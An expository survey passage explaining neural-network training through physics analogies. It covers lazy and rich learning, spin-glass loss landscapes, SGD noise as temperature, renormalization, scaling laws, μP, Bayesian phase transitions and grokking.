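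In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) called the first kind lazy training and showed that it comes from the scale of the output rather than from width as such. Multiplying the output by a large number makes almost any model lazy, provided that its output starts near zero, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. The other kind is now usually called rich, and very wide networks can also learn this way if the developer scales their output down further as the width increases.

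Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment from this work in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The teacher has three hidden units and the student has 200. Both receive two numbers as input, so each unit's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow on a flat plot. When the student's output was multiplied by 0.1, its arrows grew much longer and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When the output was multiplied by 30, the arrows barely moved, but the loss still fell, so this lazy student learned to imitate the teacher on its training data without forming units like the teacher's.

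Simon and colleagues compare this to the way materials deform. A small force deforms a metal bar elastically, in proportion to the force, and leaves its atomic structure the same, while a larger force deforms it plastically and changes that structure. The comparison captures the main point, that a small response leaves the internal structure unchanged. But an elastic bar springs back when the force stops, whereas a lazy network keeps what it has learned.

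Lazy learning also gave poor results on real photographs. Chizat and colleagues trained wide versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Ordinary training reached accuracies of 90% and 91% on new pictures, and lazy training reached 62% and 57%. This gap exaggerates how much fixed features reduce accuracy. The lazy networks did no better on their training pictures than on new ones, which suggests that they were also hard to optimise, and an older method with random fixed features reached 84%. Ordinary training still beat every fixed-feature method in the comparison.

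Internal structure therefore grows only in the rich regime. Nobody plans the weights of a lazy network either, but it can use only the features its random starting weights provide, so training would not give it a wheel detector like InceptionV1's. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model for a particular purpose, is close to lazy. If that is right, most of the model's structure forms earlier, and fine-tuning mainly changes how the model uses that structure.

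### Beyond linear networks

Even among linear networks, the logistic law is exact only for two layers of weights. With three layers, Saxe and colleagues found that early growth is proportional to a^(4/3) rather than to a, so a component's percentage growth rate increases as it gets larger, unlike that of an ordinary population. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) show that in networks with smooth nonlinear functions, depth affects the length of the first plateau through the number of layers that start with small weights. If two layers do, halving those weights lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount. If three do, halving them doubles its length, and if four do, it quadruples it.

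They also found an exception to the one-at-a-time sequence in the table above. When a deep network with a single output leaves the first plateau, it starts to learn several features of the task together, in proportions that the task and the data fix in advance.

It does carry over to some. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe two-layer networks, including nonlinear ones, in which units with tiny weights wait their turn. Each waiting unit slowly aligns with some part of the error that remains. The first to grow large enough becomes active and the loss drops, after which the process repeats with the new remaining error. Their method predicts the order, timing and size of the drops, and it matched experiments on several kinds of network. They have proved that it becomes exact for very small starting weights only in one simple kind of linear network.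 (Sudden changes in larger nonlinear networks raise further questions, which the comparison with phase transitions addresses.)

Simon and colleagues wrote that solvable nonlinear models each capture one part of learning and that nobody had unified them. A few months later, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, offered a partial unification. They showed that many kinds of layer, including those in image networks and chatbots, reduce to one simple form when the weights are close to zero. If the data also meet a condition that keeps the components separate, the strengths of the features obey the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species:

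dz/dt = z × (own growth rate − effects of all the features present)

Here z is the strength of one feature, and the effects include its own crowding and its competition or cooperation with other features. When the features don't affect one another, each follows the logistic law again. So the comparison with populations extends from a single species to a community of species.

The simple form works only when the weights are small. In tests on artificial data, it followed real training almost exactly when the starting weights had a typical size of 0.01, but visibly departed from it at 0.2. The simple form also omits part of how attention layers work. An attention layer lets a language model draw on some earlier words more than others, but in the simple form the weights that select the words drop out, and the layer just takes an average. Ziyin and colleagues therefore describe the start of such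 a layer's learning better than its eventual behavior.

The growth law also depends on the learning rule. Muon, a newer alternative to plain gradient descent used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update so that all its components have the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version on two-layer linear networks. In this version, all components grow at the same speed, and the time each one needs is proportional to √s, so the weak ones finish first. This is the reverse of the order in the table, although the network and data are the same.

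The change in order can affect what a network learns. In one experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple task, and trained it on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With gradient descent, the network learned the shared rule and gave correct answers for the other pairings. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings just as well but largely failed on the rest.

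## Energy, temperature and scale: analogies from statistical physics

The growth equations follow each component of a network separately, which is infeasible for a network with billions of weights and complicated data. Physicists have the same difficulty with a litre of air, which contains more than 10²² molecules. Statistical mechanics explains why a few summary variables, such as pressure and temperature, are usually enough to describe such a system. Its central rule is that a system at temperature T is found in a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), if T is measured in units of energy. A cold system therefore stays mostly in low-energy states, and heating it makes higher-energy states more likely. A network also has a huge number of interacting parts, and developers mostly watch one summary number, the loss, so physicists have tried treating the loss as an energy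 and the randomness of training as heat.

### Memories as low-energy states

The Ising model describes a magnet as a set of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), whose energy is lower when neighbours point the same way. In a spin glass, some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, at random. If spins A and B have lower energy when aligned, and so do B and C, but A and C have lower energy when opposed, no arrangement minimises the energy of all three pairs. A large spin glass has many such conflicts, so it has a great many low-energy states.

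Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used such states as memories. Every unit in the network connects to every other. To store a pattern, Hopfield added 1 to the weight between two units if the pattern gives them the same value, and subtracted 1 if it gives them opposite values. The network then updates one unit at a time. A unit becomes +1 if the weighted sum of the others is positive, and −1 if it is negative. The energy is

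E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where s is the state of a unit, w is the weight between two units, and the sum runs over all i and j that differ. No update can raise this energy, so the network settles into a state from which no single change would lower it.

A network of four units stores the pattern + + − −. When the units match that pattern, all six pairs are satisfied and the energy is −6. Flipping the first unit leaves three pairs satisfied and three not, which raises the energy to 0. The weighted sum reaching that unit is +3, which flips it back and restores the memory.

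With symmetric weights, a Hopfield network is mathematically the same as an Ising model. In simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled 5 stored patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half came back with fewer than 5 errors, and the rest ended up quite different from what was stored. Hopfield concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N memories. In 1985 Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used spin glass theory to calculate a limit of about 0.14N. The analogy had thus produced a tested prediction, and Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Biologists have since used the model for other purposes, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews its use for cells that settle into one type or another.

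But Hopfield's network isn't trained by gradient descent. A formula sets its weights, and the energy falls while the network recalls something, with the weights held fixed. To apply spin glasses to training, physicists had to change what corresponds to what:

| Spin glass | Hopfield's network | Training as a spin glass |
|---|---|---|
| Spins, which change | Activations | Weights |
| Couplings, which stay fixed | Weights | Training data |
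| Energy, which falls | A function of the activations | The loss |

Zdeborová argues in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020) that the early physics of neural networks was not yet a theory of deep learning because it assumed data without structure, covered networks of at most two layers, and did not solve the equations of gradient-based training. Some of its findings matter now, though. According to *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes*, physicists studying simple one-layer networks were the first to identify double descent, in which a network's error on new data can fall as the network gets larger, rise around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then fall again.

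### The loss landscape as a spin glass

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why training does not get stuck in poor local minima. These are points where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although much better solutions exist elsewhere. Twenty-five years later, Zdeborová listed the question as still open.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) compared the loss of a neural network to the energy of a spin glass. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path whose units are all active contributes the input's value times the product of the weights along it. In some spin glasses, the energy is also a sum of products, each combining a random coupling with three or more spins. Under several assumptions, Choromanska and colleagues showed that the loss of a network with H layers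 of weights has the same form as the energy of a spin glass whose spins interact in groups of H.

Mathematicians already knew that when that spin glass is large, almost all its local minima lie in a band just above the lowest possible energy. Above that band, the flat points are nearly always saddles, where the energy still falls in some directions. If networks are similar, gradient descent will pass the saddles and reach the band, where it hardly matters which minimum it finds.

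However, the calculation relies on unrealistic assumptions. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, 10,000 paths lead from each pixel to the output, and all of them carry the same pixel value, but the calculation gives each path its own independent random number. It also assumes that whether a path is active does not depend on the input, whereas a real ReLU network distinguishes inputs partly by which units they activate.

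Choromanska and colleagues checked the conclusion on real networks, training 1,000 at each of several sizes to recognise small images of handwritten digits. Small networks sometimes ended with a high loss, while large ones all ended with similar losses, as the theory suggests. The correlation between losses on training images and on new ones also fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so looking for the very lowest minimum would help less in a large network.

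This agreement is encouraging, but a landscape with no bad minima would give the same result. In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether anyone could remove them. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLU but still needed strong assumptions. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin glasses as a convenient test case for gradient descent. The review *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (2025) still describes an equivalence beyond idealised networks as a hope.

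The two explanations do make different predictions about how training proceeds. After sudden cooling, the kind of spin glass that Choromanska and colleagues used gets stuck among its highest and widest minima, and a large one would take exponentially long to reach the bottom. The spin glass also ages, meaning it changes more slowly the longer it has been cold.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for this behaviour in four image networks with between about 60,000 and 300 million weights. They recorded how far the weights moved after different waiting times. The networks aged while the loss was falling, but the ageing stopped as the loss approached zero, its lowest possible value. After that, the weights drifted near the bottom of the landscape. A network of a type thought to have no barriers between its solutions slowed down in the same way, so the slowing probably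 comes from a growing number of flat directions rather than from barriers.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut one network from 10,000 hidden units to 10. The smaller network's loss levelled off well above zero, and its weights moved much like the spins in a glass. The comparison therefore seems to hold for networks too small for their data, a kind developers try to avoid.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, made a similar comparison with ordinary glasses, which are made of particles rather than spins. In these glasses, each particle spends a long time trapped in a cage of its neighbours. They trained about 10,000 small networks and found nothing like caging. They also found no temperature above zero at which the time the networks took to change grew without limit, as it does in a glass. But the networks did age at low temperatures, and the similarity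 between earlier and later weights decayed over time roughly as a standard theory of glasses predicts.

Spin-glass methods have been more successful when researchers used them to study networks directly, without assuming that a network is a spin glass. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews work on a one-layer network whose weights can only be +1 or −1. If the labels are random, the network can fit up to about 0.83 examples per weight. Almost all its solutions are isolated, so changing a few weights ruins them, and an algorithm that searched for typical solutions would take exponentially long. Yet practical algorithms succeed by finding rare solutions in dense clusters, which also do better on new data when the labels follow a rule. Above about 0.77 examples per weight, the clusters appear to break apart, and Zecchina and Perrupato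 report the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can then find a solution, although many exist.

They describe a similar result for a two-layer network with more weights than it needs. None of the algorithms tested could fit the data until the network was large enough for the clusters to merge, which was some way beyond the size at which solutions first exist. This explains how extra weights can make training easier. It also shows that reasoning from typical states, the usual approach in statistical mechanics, can mislead, because training doesn't end in a typical solution.

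The spin glass has been a useful hint about how large networks train, but its clearest prediction failed. Some researchers now apply it elsewhere. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) treats a network's internal codes for its inputs, rather than its weights, as the glassy system, and reports that trained models match the resulting predictions.

### Gradient noise as heat

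Molecules in warm water jostle a floating grain of pollen at random, and more strongly as the water gets hotter. SGD jostles the weights, because a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the slope. Averaging over a batch of B examples makes the variance of this estimate proportional to 1/B. The step multiplies the estimate by the learning rate η, so the random part of one step has a variance proportional to η²/B. A smaller learning rate also needs more steps to cover the same ground, in proportion to 1/η. Over a fixed stretch of training, the noise is therefore proportional to

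η / B

and researchers often call this ratio the temperature of SGD. A learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 256 gives the same temperature as 0.2 with batches of 512, so the two should train alike if they process the same number of examples.

Developers call this the linear scaling rule, and it works over a wide range of batch sizes. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues at Facebook raised the learning rate for an image network from its usual 0.1 to 3.2 and the batch size from 256 to 8,192. They began with a lower learning rate to avoid early instability, and the network reached almost the same accuracy as before. Accuracy dropped when the batches were several times larger than 8,192.

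The rule of doubling the learning rate when the batch size doubles is weaker evidence for the temperature analogy than it looks, because simple arithmetic gives the same rule without involving temperature. Suppose two batches of 256 examples have slopes g₁ and g₂. Two steps at a learning rate of 0.1 move the weight by 0.1 × (g₁ + g₂). The combined batch has an average slope of (g₁ + g₂)/2, so one step at 0.2 moves the weight by the same amount. The match is only approximate, because the first of the two smaller steps slightly changes the slope used for the second.

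The physics is more useful for adaptive optimisers, where it is less obvious how the learning rate should change with batch size. These optimisers, which many developers use, adjust the step size for each weight according to its recent slopes. Simon and colleagues describe later work that extended the same treatment of noise to these methods and concluded that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. By this rule, a developer who increases the batch size from 256 to 1,024 should double the learning rate, not quadruple it.

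The temperature analogy mostly fails to predict where training ends up. In a system at thermal equilibrium, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−E/T). That formula requires noise that is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the system's position. SGD noise is stronger in some directions than others, changes as the weights change, and almost disappears once the network fits every example. Kerr Winter and Janssen considered it so unlike physical heat that they added artificial noise for their measurements over time.

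In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* (2018), Chaudhari and Soatto found that the noise in deep networks is uneven and can be confined to as little as 1% of the available directions. They proved that, with such noise, SGD favours the low points of a different function from the training loss. Near the end of training, its most likely paths are closed loops. This means it has not reached equilibrium, where it would be equally likely to go round a loop in either direction.

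The learning rate also affects training in ways unrelated to noise. If each step uses the whole dataset, the slopes are exact and the temperature should be zero. In the one-weight example with input 2 and output 6, the curvature of the loss is 8, and gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate η exceeds 2/8 = 0.25. This is why a learning rate of 0.3 drove the weight away from the answer. In a real network the curvature can change. Simon and colleagues describe how, during training without batches, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. The learning rate thus limits the curvature around the network's current weights, even without randomness.

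*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the thermal picture to the loss of language models. It assumes a loss landscape shaped like a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downwards. Noise makes the weights bounce between the walls while they drift slowly downstream. In a simple valley whose walls have curvature h, with learning rate η and noise variance σ², the bouncing adds about ησ²/4 to the loss. The curvature cancels out because steeper walls confine the weights more tightly but also raise the loss faster. Similarly, stiff and loose vibrations in a warm solid hold the same average energy, which physicists call equipartition.

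The picture explains why developers start with a high learning rate and lower it towards the end. A high rate moves the weights downstream quickly but keeps them bouncing, which adds to the loss. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes nine-tenths of that extra loss but makes progress downstream much slower. Liu and colleagues derived learning-rate schedules from their solvable model, which they report agrees well with the training of real language models. The temperature analogy therefore gives tested predictions about the loss and about how to set the learning rate, but it doesn't predict which weights training will reach.

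### Conserved quantities and entropic forces

In physics, symmetries lead to conserved quantities (Noether's theorem). Momentum is conserved, for example, because the laws of motion are the same everywhere. Networks have symmetries too. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. With two weights p and q in sequence, the output depends only on their product, and p² − q² stays constant when training takes very small steps. This is because the loss is flat along the direction of the symmetry, so gradient descent doesn't push the weights that way. This is why p could hardly move in the lazy example, where p started at 10 and q at 0. Training had to reach a product of 1 while keeping p² − q² at 100. Simon and colleagues list similar laws for several parts of modern networks, including attention layers, and note that SGD breaks them slightly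 and predictably.

For the two weights, if the error on an example is e, the input is 1 and the learning rate is η, a step of gradient descent multiplies p² − q² by exactly 1 − η²e². When the data is noisy, the error never stays at zero, so this difference keeps shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.01 and errors of about 1, it halves roughly every 7,000 steps. The weights slowly become equal in size, although the loss is the same for 10 × 0.1 as for 1 × 1.

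*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) builds a general theory of such effects and calls them entropic forces. The term comes from the physics of materials such as rubber. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists say the band minimises free energy, which combines energy with the number of available arrangements. The cause is a little different in the two-weight example, where the noise is weakest when the weights are equal and finite steps carry them towards lower noise. The analogy is still a useful hint because it draws attention to differences between solutions with the same loss.

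### Zooming out step by step

Physicists often want to know how a material behaves on a large scale without tracking every atom. In renormalization, they repeatedly average over the smallest details and work out which rules describe the parts that remain.

The simplest example is an Ising model in which the spins form a line. Let K be the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature, and start with K = 1. If nothing else affects them, two neighbours are then e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely to agree as to disagree. Now remove every second spin. If the spins on either side of a removed one agree, its two possible states contribute statistical weights of e² and e⁻², a total of 7.52. If they disagree, its two states contribute 1 each, a total of 2. Neighbouring spins in the remaining line are therefore 7.52/2 = 3.76 times as likely to agree as to disagree. A direct coupling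 with e^(2K) = 3.76, or K ≈ 0.66, would give the same ratio.

The shortened chain is an Ising model again, with a weaker coupling, so the calculation can start over:

| Original spacing between the remaining spins | Coupling | Odds of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.01 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.26 |

In a one-dimensional chain of spins, the coupling between spins shrinks towards zero as we zoom out, so distant spins hardly affect one another and the chain can't become a permanent magnet at any temperature above absolute zero. On a two-dimensional grid, one particular coupling stays the same as we zoom out, and a system with that coupling looks similar at every scale. Zooming out also shrinks the effects of many of a material's details, which is why quite different materials can behave identically on a large scale.

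The layers of an image network seem to do something similar. Early units respond to small edges, and later ones to wheels and cars. In *An exact mapping between the variational renormalization group and deep learning* (2014), Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab made the comparison precise for one kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. Like Hopfield's network, it has an energy, but its units switch at random with probabilities that depend on that energy. It has one visible layer for the data and one hidden layer, with connections only between the two. In one form of renormalization, a physicist chooses a function that relates the coarse spins to the fine ones. Mehta and Schwab showed that the energy of a restricted Boltzmann machine can define such a function, with the hidden units as the coarse spins. A stack of these machines corresponds to several rounds of renormalization. When they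 trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on states of a two-dimensional Ising model, the hidden units came to respond to compact patches of spins, much like the blocks physicists use.

In the first version of *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Henry Lin and Max Tegmark disputed the mapping and offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta replied the same year that the counterexample rested on a misunderstanding of the renormalization method and was compatible with their result. The later version, written with David Rolnick, points out a difference that holds regardless of this dispute. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet has decided beforehand that large-scale properties are the ones that matter, which resembles learning with labels, whereas a Boltzmann machine trains without labels or any other criterion for which properties matter.

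The correspondence may well be exact, but it explains little about what training does. One can write a Boltzmann machine as a step of renormalization, but training won't necessarily produce a good step. Many tasks also depend on details that zooming out would destroy. If a network has to tell a finely checked cloth from a plain grey one, averaging over blocks of pixels makes the two identical. Chatbots and modern image networks are not stacks of Boltzmann machines, so for them renormalization offers only a hint of an explanation. Simon and colleagues mention it only as a possible model for why separately trained networks often resemble one another.

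### Scaling laws and dimensionless numbers

Renormalization is best known for explaining power laws. Near certain phase transitions, a material's properties vary as a power of the distance from the transition, and physicists can calculate the exponent from general facts such as the number of dimensions. Neural networks also follow power laws. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss on new text falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power, when the other two are not limiting it. The exponent for the number of weights was about 0.076, so ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, and a thousand times as many multiply it by about 0.59.

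These neural scaling laws let developers estimate the loss of a large model from a series of small ones, but developers find the exponent by fitting a curve to the small models' results. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from the data and the architecture, although recent work has made some progress. They list several candidate explanations, including the number of dimensions along which the data really varies and networks' ability to store more features than they have units. The exponent may also depend on the optimiser.

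Power laws have many causes, so scaling laws do not show that a network is near a physical transition. Suppose that a task consists of many separate skills, that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and that a network of size n learns the n most common. The remaining loss comes from the rarer skills, whose frequencies add up to roughly 1/n. This is a power law with an exponent of 1, and it comes entirely from the data. Scaling laws predict well, as Kepler's laws of planetary motion did before Newton explained them, but so far their only connection with the physics of transitions is shared vocabulary.

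Physics offers a different kind of help when engineers need to go from a small system to a large one. Whether water flows smoothly through a pipe or becomes turbulent depends on the Reynolds number:

density × speed × pipe diameter / viscosity

Water moving at 0.1 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000. Water moving at 0.2 metres per second through a pipe half as wide has the same Reynolds number and the same flow pattern. An engineer can therefore test a small pipe and apply the result to a large one without solving the equations of turbulence.

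Developers would like to do the same with the learning rate, since trying out many values on a large model is very expensive. Usually the best value for a narrow network is too high for a wide one. Suppose that a unit receives n inputs of size 1, and that a training step changes each of its weights by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum. With 100 inputs, the sum rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs, it rises by 100, which may wreck what the network has learned. The random starting weights partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of n, and they need a different correction for width than the training steps do.

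The maximal update parameterization, or μP, corrects each of these settings separately. It sets each one to a constant times a power of the width, with the power chosen so that the features keep changing by a sensible amount at any width. For the weights in the example, the step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. Simon and colleagues explain that only two kinds of limit are possible if training is to neither stall nor diverge. One corresponds to lazy learning and the other to rich learning, and μP gives the rich one.

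The main prediction of μP is that the best constant for a narrow network will also be close to the best for a wide one. In 2022 Yang and colleagues confirmed this for transformers of different widths. The best learning rate fell as the network got wider under the usual rules, but hardly moved under μP. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. This model outperformed the published model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model once. Researchers have since worked out similar rules for depth.

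μP is a tested prediction with obvious practical value, but nobody derived it from the flow of water. Yang and colleagues calculated it from the equations of the network itself, and what it has in common with the Reynolds number is the method of asking which combinations of settings stay fixed as a system grows. Its guarantee is also weaker. Two flows with the same Reynolds number match at any size if the pipes have the same shape, whereas the calculation behind μP is exact only for infinitely wide networks. According to Simon and colleagues, the theory doesn't yet fully explain why the best settings stabilise at the much smaller widths that developers use.

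## Phase transitions and sudden changes during training

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly, but some abilities can appear within a short stretch of training, or in a large model but not in a slightly smaller one. Researchers often call such changes phase transitions, after physical changes such as the freezing of water. The term has an exact meaning in physics, and until recently few researchers had checked whether the changes in networks fit it.

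### What physicists mean by a phase transition

An order parameter is a measurable quantity that is small in one state of a system and large in another. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the spins align. A control parameter is a condition that the experimenter varies, such as temperature. In a phase transition, a small change in the control parameter produces an abrupt change in the order parameter. This change is more abrupt in larger systems and perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large one.

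The size of a system matters because the underlying laws are smooth. Suppose a system of N particles has two possible states, and the second is e^(Nt) times as probable as the first at a distance t from the changeover. The table gives the probability of the second state just below and just above the changeover.

| Particles | t = −0.01 | t = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 52% |
| 100 | 27% | 73% |
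| 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

In a first-order transition, such as melting, the order parameter jumps and the two phases can exist side by side, as ice and water do at 0 °C. In a continuous transition, such as heated iron losing its magnetism, the order parameter falls to zero without a jump but fluctuates more strongly near the transition.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the physics standard for a phase transition to neural networks. A steep curve does not meet that standard on its own, because most experiments have no large-system limit built in. The order parameter should also be something other than the test score it is meant to explain, since a jump in the score may come from the test rather than the network.

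AI researchers use the term "phase transition" for changes along three axes, the first of which is training time. A physicist sets the temperature and lets the system settle, whereas a network halfway through training has not settled. Sudden changes over time also don't need a large system, since the logistic solution gives a long plateau and then a quick rise in a network with only two weights.

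The second axis is model size. In physics, a transition is sharper in a larger system, but something else, such as a change in temperature, triggers it. When an ability appears only above a certain model size, size has to both trigger the transition and make it sharper.

The third is the amount of data in a Bayesian account of learning. This comes closest to the physics and has its own mathematics.

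### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible set of weights instead of choosing one set. Each probability is proportional to the set's probability before any data arrived times e^(−nL), where n is the number of data points and L is the average loss on them. The probability of each state of a physical system at a fixed temperature has the same form, with energy divided by temperature in place of nL. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how the total probability is divided between regions of weights.

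A region's share depends on its lowest loss and on how many of the weights near its best point have almost as low a loss. The learning coefficient, λ, measures the second factor. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks.

If there is one weight w and the loss is w², the values of w with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. Two independent weights of this kind give a λ of 1. But two weights in sequence whose product should be 3 have a curve of perfect solutions, so only one direction is constrained and λ is ½ again. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that the weights can vary a lot with little increase in loss.

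With n data points, only weights within about 1/n of the minimum loss keep much probability, and they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ). Multiplying this by e^(−nL) and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.20 and a λ of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.15 and a λ of 60.

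| Data points | F, simple | F, complex | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 269 | 564 | Simple |
| 9,000 | 1,891 | 1,896 | Simple |
| 9,200 | 1,931 | 1,928 | Complex |
| 20,000 | 4,099 | 3,594 | Complex |

The switch comes near n = 9,100, where the complex solution's lower loss offsets its larger λ. It is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The simple solution is about 190 times as probable as the complex one at 9,000 data points, but about 40 times less probable at 9,200. If both learning coefficients were ten times larger, as they might be in a larger network, the switch would come near 117,000 data points and would be about 13 times sharper relative to n. This kind of transition therefore meets the physicist's definition of a phase transition.

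Applying the formula to gradient descent takes several assumptions. In ordinary training the dataset stays the same while the number of steps grows, so some measure based on steps has to replace n, the number of training examples. Gradient descent also follows a single path instead of sampling weights according to their probability, and it may never cross from one region of weights to a better one. The formula leaves out smaller terms and is accurate only for large n.

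*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of transition in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network compresses six features, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the input from them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in the good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and leaves out the sixth. A hexagon represents all six, which lowers the loss by about 30% but raises λ from 7 to 8.5, because it fixes three more parameters, each of which adds ½.

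The theory predicted that the more probable solution would switch from a pentagon to a hexagon at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights according to their Bayesian probability, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This result supports the free energy formula for Bayesian learning in this small network.

SGD only partly followed the Bayesian pattern. In training runs on 1,000 data points, the loss paused on plateaus that corresponded to known solutions, mostly variants of a square, and each drop to a lower plateau came with a rise in the estimated λ. But no run switched from pentagon to hexagon, even though the hexagon was by then the more probable solution. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker link, in which every transition during training has an underlying Bayesian transition, but a Bayesian transition need not produce one in training. Their analysis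 supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks could memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to get new examples right, which they called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

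Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It uses five such circles, each with a different frequency. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

They then went back to earlier snapshots of the network and measured how well it did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 epochs the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 the circular mechanism grew steadily, although scores on new pairs hardly moved. Those scores improved suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay, a rule that continually shrinks all the weights, drove the change because the circular mechanism needs smaller weights than memorisation does.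 Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

The jump in test accuracy was the late, visible result of a gradual change. Nanda and colleagues had to know the trained network's mechanism before they could measure that change, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, who treated memorisation and the general mechanism as two competing circuits. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, so there should be a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. They predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on too little data, and that a network trained on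 close to the critical amount would generalise late and only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions. This trade-off resembles the one between simple and complex solutions in the free energy formula, although Varma and colleagues reached it by comparing circuits.

### Does grokking get sharper with size?

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived a phase transition with all the parts that physicists require. In their main example, a network learns to imitate a target function that depends on only one direction in the input. The order parameter is how closely a unit's incoming weights align with that direction. They added random noise to training, let the networks settle, and used the noise strength as a control parameter.

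With strong noise, every unit's alignment fluctuates around zero. The theory predicts that when the noise falls below a critical level, some units jump to an alignment near 1 while the rest stay near zero, much as droplets form in a vapour that has not all condensed. This coexistence is typical of a first-order transition. Rubin and colleagues tested the prediction on ensembles of 200 networks. They began with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, then scaled all three up together. The transition sharpened at a noise variance of about 0.18, as predicted. The networks also began to learn the harder, cubic part of the target with about a hundredth of the data a lazy network would need.

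These results concern networks that have settled, so they don't explain the 10,000-epoch delay. One approximation in the calculation also removes the gap between performance on training data and on new data, which is the most striking feature of grokking. Rubin and colleagues did observe the same change in the units when the data was limited. They established a phase transition in the features a network forms, but its connection to the delay is indirect.

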